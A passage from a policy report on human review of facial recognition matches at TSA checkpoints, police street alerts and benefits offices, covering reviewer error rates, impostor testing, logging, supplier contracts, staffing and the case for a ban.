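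Hiding the software's decisions from reviewers will not remove most errors. The volunteers Edakoth and colleagues tested never saw those decisions but still accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false matches.

A second reviewer would catch some of those errors, but requiring both to agree would also discard more correct matches. The table uses the volunteers' results to estimate how three rules would perform, assuming reviewers make mistakes independently.

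| Rule | False matches accepted | Genuine matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 21% | 67% |
| Two reviewers must both accept | 4% | 45% |
| Majority of three | 11% | 75% |

The two-person rule suits street alerts and criminal searches, where a false match does the most harm. At a benefits office, it would wrongly reject more honest claimants, so a majority of three would be better. The third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree. The genuine pairs in the experiment were unusually hard to match, so all three rules should accept more correct matches in practice.

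Real reviewers will also make some of the same mistakes as each other. Yorke saw the same problem when she had a language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic, using eight different set-ups. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' answer.

### Better reviewers and better-matched software

Specialist examiners make fewer mistakes than other staff, but they compare faces feature by feature, which takes longer than an officer has at a gate. It makes sense to reserve them for matches that could lead to an arrest, a fraud charge or the loss of a benefit.

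Agencies may be able to make ordinary reviewers more accurate more cheaply. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced people became more accurate when told to focus on particular facial features, although some training methods help more than others. Selecting people who are already good at the task may help more, because passport officers' abilities vary widely.

An agency can also choose software whose mistakes people are more likely to notice. At the rates found in the Edakoth experiment, reviewers would accept about 15 of every 90 of the hardest false matches from two of the algorithms, but 26 of every 90 from another that was about equally accurate. The agency would need a larger test before relying on that ranking.

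Such a test would not cost much. The agency would run each product on a set of photos, pick out the highest-scoring pairs of strangers and show them to its own staff. Most volunteers finished their 12 pairs within ten minutes, so all 801 spent a total of roughly 130 hours. The agency should run the test before signing a contract, because changing suppliers later can take months.

International testing standards do not yet require tests of how well human reviewers and facial recognition software perform together. According to Edakoth and colleagues, the main biometric series, ISO/IEC 19795, focuses on the accuracy of the algorithm. Separate forensic guidelines describe a reviewer's procedures but do not measure this combined performance.

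### Other evidence before detention

Evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as a fingerprint, a phone record or an alibi, can expose an error that another look at the photos would miss. Detroit now requires independent evidence before a line-up.

The argument for this safeguard is based on the wrongful arrests described earlier, not on a controlled comparison, so nobody knows how many correct leads investigators would lose by using it. They would sometimes have to leave a guilty suspect free while they looked for more evidence.

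Making a person wait on the street while a face match is confirmed can itself become a detention. A workable rule would let an officer ask questions and look at documents, but require stronger evidence than the match before holding the person. It would also have to forbid officers from ignoring a document that contradicts the match, a practice ICE officials reportedly allow.

### Logs and published errors

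To know whether review works, an agency must record what the software returned, what the reviewer decided and what later proved true. PCLOB asked TSA to count five things:

- travellers processed by each type of face matching
- travellers checked by an officer alone
- travellers who declined the scan
- false non-matches that an officer corrected
- impostors whom the checkpoint detected

TSA had not set up its systems to collect these figures, but PCLOB's staff knew of no technical reason why it could not. If changing the software proved too expensive, observers could count a sample.

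The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of how well human review works. If reviewers never reject a match, either the software has made no false matches or the reviewers approve everything. Mixing in decoys, which are pairs of photos known to show different people, would show which explanation is right.

Logging can conflict with privacy. TSA's scanners delete photos within seconds, which protects travellers but leaves nothing to examine if someone later disputes a result. Totals are enough to monitor an airport checkpoint and require no extra personal data. When a match contributes to an arrest or a refused benefit, the agency should keep the two images, the score and the reviewer's decision so that the person can challenge the result.

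An agency also has to protect its logs from the people they cover. A log is poor evidence if too many people have permission to change it. *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* (Kimery, 2026) describes weak access controls at TSA, which make this a real risk there.

Publishing the results lets outsiders find problems that an agency has kept to itself, such as the bias in British custody-photo searches.

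The choice of which cases to count can make published figures misleading. In Yorke's experiment, leaving out the questions on which the eight set-ups disagreed raised measured accuracy from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent without changing any answers. A police force could make its system look more accurate in the same way by leaving out alerts that officers never confirmed. It should publish false alerts both as a share of all alerts and as a share of all faces scanned, and list unconfirmed alerts separately. It would also have to pay for tests with volunteers to estimate how many wanted people the cameras miss.

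### Contracts and complaints

A contractor could copy passengers' documents without TSA knowing, and reviewers at the checkpoint had no way to see this. A contract could require TSA's approval for each extraction, a log that the contractor cannot edit, and proof of deletion. Repairs might take longer if an official had to approve access first.

The inspector general has not named the company that had the access. TSA's current contract for the scanners is with IDEMIA and runs for seven years from 2023, with a ceiling of $128 million, according to Biometric Update. In a contract that long, an agency also needs the right to test new versions and to demand repairs if accuracy falls.

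Someone has to check whether the supplier follows the terms. In May 2025, PCLOB's staff judged TSA's security controls reasonable after reading restricted documents. The inspector general's audit found the contractor's access 16 months later.

Complaints can reveal errors that logs and audits miss, provided the person who receives them can correct the record. The best evidence comes from the British border watchlist, where officers' reports led to thousands of corrections once the officers had a working form. The public needs a similar way to report errors, and agencies must tell people when they were stopped because of a match or a record.

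PCLOB recommended that TSA add face scans as a complaint category on its web forms and phone menus, send those complaints to one office and look for patterns in them. The cost should be modest at first, since TSA has identified few such complaints, but the number would probably rise once passengers knew where to complain.

### Testing with impostors

PCLOB made 13 recommendations to TSA. The most important for human review is to send testers through checkpoints as impostors. TSA already runs similar covert tests with hidden guns and explosives. PCLOB's staff wanted the tests to measure how well officers detect impostors, both alone and with the machines. They also suggested that an agency outside DHS run the tests, and that TSA publish as much of the results as security allowed.

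A fairly small number of tests can rule out a very bad checkpoint. If each impostor has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that a checkpoint stops all of them in *n* tests is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If impostors pass 5 per cent of the time, the chance that none passes in 60 tests is 4.6 per cent. A higher pass rate would make that result even less likely, so if no impostor passes in 60 tests, the true rate is probably below 5 per cent. Stronger assurance takes many more tests.

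| Tests in which no impostor passes | True pass rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These rates are percentages of impostors, not of all travellers. If one impostor got through in 60 tests, the upper limit would rise from 5 to about 8 per cent.

TSA would need a larger sample to compare machines with officers. If officers miss 14 per cent of impostors, as in the Sydney passport test, and machines miss 5 per cent, TSA would need about 165 tests of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

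Testers should carry documents belonging to people who look like them, since officers would easily stop someone carrying a random stranger's passport. Forged documents that carry the tester's own photo need a separate test. TSA would also have to spread the tests across airports, shifts and officers, since 60 attempts at one checkpoint would reveal little about the others.

The DHS inspector general's covert tests examined, among other things, how officers responded to the facial recognition systems' results, according to Biometric Update. This tested human review directly, but the public cannot see the findings.

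Secrecy can also keep results from the people who need to act on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a classified audit whose findings DHS kept from TSA's leaders for more than five months. The auditors repeatedly asked the department to lift or change the restrictions and got no answer. The Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2019) had already concluded that TSA needed to choose more of its covert tests according to risk and address the vulnerabilities they found. A testing programme therefore needs someone with the authority to demand repairs, and a deadline for making them.

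### What became of PCLOB's other recommendations

PCLOB cannot compel TSA to adopt its proposals, and there is little public sign that TSA has adopted them. The table lists the proposals most relevant to human review and shows what was publicly known about them by December 2026.

| Recommendation | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Test officers and machines with impostors | Partly met by the inspector general's tests, with results withheld |
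| Publish usage and error counts | No regular figures |
| Set limits on differences between groups, and make suppliers fix systems that exceed them | No published standard |
| Create a procedure for complaints about face scans | None announced |
| Restore the DHS facial recognition directive or replace it | Still archived, with only some of its rules in the general AI directive |
| Audit compliance regularly | One inspector general's audit of data handling, but no published schedule |

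The two partial successes came from the inspector general, who had the power to do the work without PCLOB, so they are weak evidence that the recommendations changed TSA's behaviour. TSA may have made changes it has not announced.

PCLOB also asked TSA to replace five overlapping privacy assessments with one, to stop calling established systems "pilots" and to justify keeping photos from one-to-many checks for 24 hours. It asked DHS to study whether an attacker could turn a face template back into a recognisable picture. CBP had relied on its supplier's assurance that this was impossible, but the US National Academies reported in 2024 that templates can generally be reversed, with some difficulty.

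### How many officers to keep

Every safeguard that sends a doubtful case to a person depends on having someone available. Suppose a checkpoint handles 10,000 travellers a day, 15 per cent of them in the busiest hour, and a manual check takes one minute.

| Share the system fails to recognise | Manual checks a day | Officer time a day | Officers needed in the busiest hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 |
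| 5% | 500 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 20 hours | 3 |
| 100% (system switched off) | 10,000 | 167 hours | 25 |

At 1 per cent, the manual checks take only 100 minutes a day, and a manager might conclude that one officer with other duties could handle them. At 5 per cent, the busiest hour brings 75 minutes of work. A single officer would fall behind, leaving travellers waiting, and would be under pressure to look less carefully at a time when the machine might be faulty.

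Failure rates can plausibly vary this much. Face matching succeeded for 98 per cent of black volunteers, the lowest rate of any group in DHS's tests, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). In the Touchless ID prototype, the software that finds a face in the picture was between 88 and 97 per cent accurate, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). If an officer had to take over whenever it failed, 10,000 travellers a day would require 300 to 1,200 manual checks. The true number would be lower because some travellers would succeed on a second attempt.

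A change in software can also alter the workload even if the travellers do not change. When Yorke applied one rule for referring cases to a person across her eight set-ups, it flagged between 0.9 and 41 per cent of cases. Face-matching systems may not vary as much, because her software classified text and much of the difficulty in comparing its confidence scores came from how she extracted them. But an agency should measure how an update affects referrals before it sets staffing levels.

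The calculation leaves out travellers who decline the scan, those too young for TSA to photograph, and officers' breaks. An agency that cuts its staff to match the average number of failures has no spare officers for these, or for days with more failures than usual. It could train officers in other roles to do manual checks, which costs less than keeping spare officers idle, but those it trains need regular practice and must be free to leave their usual posts.

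### When to switch a system off

An agency should decide in advance what would make it suspend a system, because it will face pressure to keep using it once it is in place. British police chiefs abandoned their stricter match threshold after forces complained. Essex Police, however, paused its cameras when a test found a disparity.

Possible triggers include a rise in false alerts, a gap between groups above an agreed limit, and reviewers accepting too many decoys. The limit must be strict enough to matter, and the British guideline of one false alert per 1,000 faces is too lenient.

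Suspension also has to be practical. Essex could park its vans and return to ordinary policing, but the checkpoint in the example would need 25 officers in its busiest hour instead of one. A manager without those officers would probably keep a faulty system running, so a promise to suspend it isn't believable without the staffing reserve.

### Ban, safeguard or automate further?

The Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, wants TSA to halt its face scans so that the public can debate them. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) sets out the group's case, drawing on travellers' reports. Nearly three in four respondents said they had received no notice of the scans, and some described verbal abuse or extra scrutiny when they tried to decline, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA’s facial recognition experiment*.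 People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the share of all travellers who received no notice could be lower.

These accounts support the best argument for a ban, which is that safeguards can fail without anyone outside the agency noticing. A right to decline does little for passengers who do not know about it or fear an officer's reaction. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary, Improve Transparency* (2025) notes that DHS had not carried out a required privacy review. A ban is easier to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether the agency uses the cameras.

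Campaigners also fear that agencies will find new uses for a system once they have it. PCLOB's staff agree that TSA's one-to-many system would be easier to adapt for other purposes than its one-to-one scanners. Beth Williams, the board member who approved their report, recommended that TSA explore comparing travellers' faces with those of known and suspected terrorists. That might improve security, but it would turn a check that passengers chose for convenience into a watchlist search.

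PCLOB's staff would let TSA continue its face scans if they remain voluntary and any expansion follows a public debate. They argue that the risk depends on how an agency builds and uses a system. A scanner that compares a traveller with one document and then deletes both images can't pick a wanted person out of a crowd. If it were banned, officers would go back to checking identities themselves, and they make mistakes too. But this position depends on safeguards that TSA and DHS have mostly not been seen to adopt.

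Supporters of further automation say that critics compare the machines with perfection instead of with people. When the IRS retreated from face checks in 2022, Stewart Baker, a former DHS official, cited studies in which "super-recognisers", people exceptionally good at recognising faces, were 81 per cent accurate and automated systems were 95 per cent accurate. He predicted that relying on staff would give taxpayers "worse service that costs more", according to Biometric Update's *ITIF, former DHS exec push back on criticisms of facial recognition use*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, added that automation would relieve overstretched tax staff. The airlines represented by Sununu also want investment in modernising the TSA.

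The experiments on human review partly support Baker's argument. People who could overrule accurate software often made the results worse, so adding a reviewer to every match is not necessarily safer. The argument is most convincing for one-to-one checks with good photos and a willing person. It has little bearing on searches of millions of photos, where even a very accurate algorithm may return a stranger.

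Castro also argued that someone the software wrongly rejects can usually retake the photo without consequence. The long waits at ID.me are evidence against this, and a second photo does not help a person whose phone is broken or whose document is out of date.

Part of the disagreement arises because the alternative to facial recognition depends on where it is used. At an airport, an officer would otherwise compare the same face with the same document, so the software's accuracy relative to the officer's matters a great deal. On a street, usually nobody would otherwise check passers-by, so evidence that software recognises faces better than an officer does not settle whether the police should check everyone who walks past.
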